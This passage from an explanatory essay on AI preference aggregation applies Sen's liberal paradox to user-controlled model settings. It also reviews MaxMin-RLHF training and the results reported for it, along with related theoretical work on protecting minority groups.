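The strict cluster ranks them c, a, b. Its members want nobody to use the mode, but if somebody must, they would rather use it themselves, because they think it would harm the others more. The permissive cluster ranks them a, b, c, because its members enjoy using the mode but would get even more enjoyment from seeing the strict cluster relax.

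| Comparison | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | the strict cluster, since only its own setting differs | c above a |
| b against c | the permissive cluster, since only its own setting differs | b above c |
| a against b | both clusters prefer a, so Pareto applies | a above b |

So c ranks above a, a above b, and b above c. Any outcome the developer picks violates either one cluster's control over its own setting or a preference that both clusters share. If each cluster sets its own mode, the outcome is b, although both prefer a to b.

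Sen's own example concerned a prude, a libertine and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two men's choices are not independent, because at most one of them can read the book. An AI system has no such limit, so there is a fourth outcome, in which the mode is on for both clusters. The paradox survives if the strict cluster ranks this outcome last and the permissive cluster ranks it first. Each cluster still prefers its own setting whatever the other does, so the outcome is still b, and both still prefer a.

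Mishra bases his claim about users' private preferences on this theorem. In his example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. One annotator ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. These rankings don't produce a cycle. Mishra lets the first annotator decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated". They disagree about the remaining pair, so the Pareto condition doesn't apply to it, and the order not fascist, complicated, fascist meets every condition. Changing the second annotator's ranking to fascist, not fascist, complicated would produce a cycle, so the error in the example doesn't affect Sen's theorem.

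A larger difficulty is that what a shared model tells everyone about a party is not a personal matter for either annotator. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes that Sen's condition is sensible when the options concern personal matters, such as the colour of someone's wallpaper. A user's own settings fit this description much better than a shared model's output does. The theorem therefore applies most directly to the separate group models Mishra recommends. Giving each group control over its own model protects private choices, but for some preferences it leads to an outcome that every group likes less than another.

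The usual reply is to count only people's preferences about their own case. The strict cluster then prefers b and c, where its mode is off, to a. The permissive cluster prefers b, where its mode is on, to both a and c. Both clusters now prefer b to a, so Pareto no longer conflicts with their choices, and b is the best outcome. Ignoring preferences about other people seems right for explicit fiction between an adult and an assistant. It is less convincing for group 1's fear that other people will injure themselves, which is more than a wish to interfere. Somebody has to decide which concerns about others count, and users cannot decide that individually through their own settings.

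Another reply is that the clusters could make a deal, with the strict cluster turning the mode on if the permissive one turns it off. Both would gain, but each would gain more by breaking the deal, so the developer would have to lock the settings to enforce it. Many people would rather accept b than lose control of their own assistant. They value the right to choose a setting more than satisfying Pareto when the shared preference is about someone else's setting.

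### Max-min training

Some methods find clusters but still produce one model for everybody. The best known is max-min training, which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to protect minorities. The method alternates between sorting users into clusters and fitting a reward model to each cluster, much like fitting a mixture model. It then trains a single language model, at each step improving it for the cluster it currently serves worst.

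In their larger experiments, GPT-4 played annotators with different tastes. When one type outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6 per cent of the majority's choices correctly but only 42.0 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. For one pair of groups, the new answers won this often:

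| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten times as many users in group A | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Standard, equal numbers | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The comparison with equal numbers is fairer because the clustering also used equal groups. Max-min training still did better for both groups, but GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the answers, and there were only 50 test prompts.

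Max-min training belongs with the methods that produce a single ranking, because everyone gets the same model and the disagreement remains. In the example where group 1 rates the warning 9 out of 10, each of the three rules gets a 0 from some group, so max-min training does best by mixing them. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, the model will refuse about 23 per cent of the time, add a warning 39 per cent of the time and answer plainly 38 per cent of the time. Each group's average rating is then 5.8, compared with 10 if each had its own rule. The result also depends on the clusters, as it does with max-min bridging. If the program merged groups 2 and 3 and averaged their ratings, the model would never refuse, and would add a warning 69 per cent of the time and answer plainly the rest.

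Shirali and colleagues prove that people's choices cannot determine who is worst off. Adding 10 points to all of group 1's ratings would change none of its choices, but the group would then never be the worst off, so max-min training would drop the refusals that only this group likes best. A weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem, because adding a constant to one group's scores raises the total for every option equally, and they show that under weak assumptions no other rule does. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat max-min protection as one case of a broader method, which maximises total satisfaction while limiting how much any person or group can lose. A developer who uses this method must still decide how large a loss to allow and whether to set the limit for individuals or groups.
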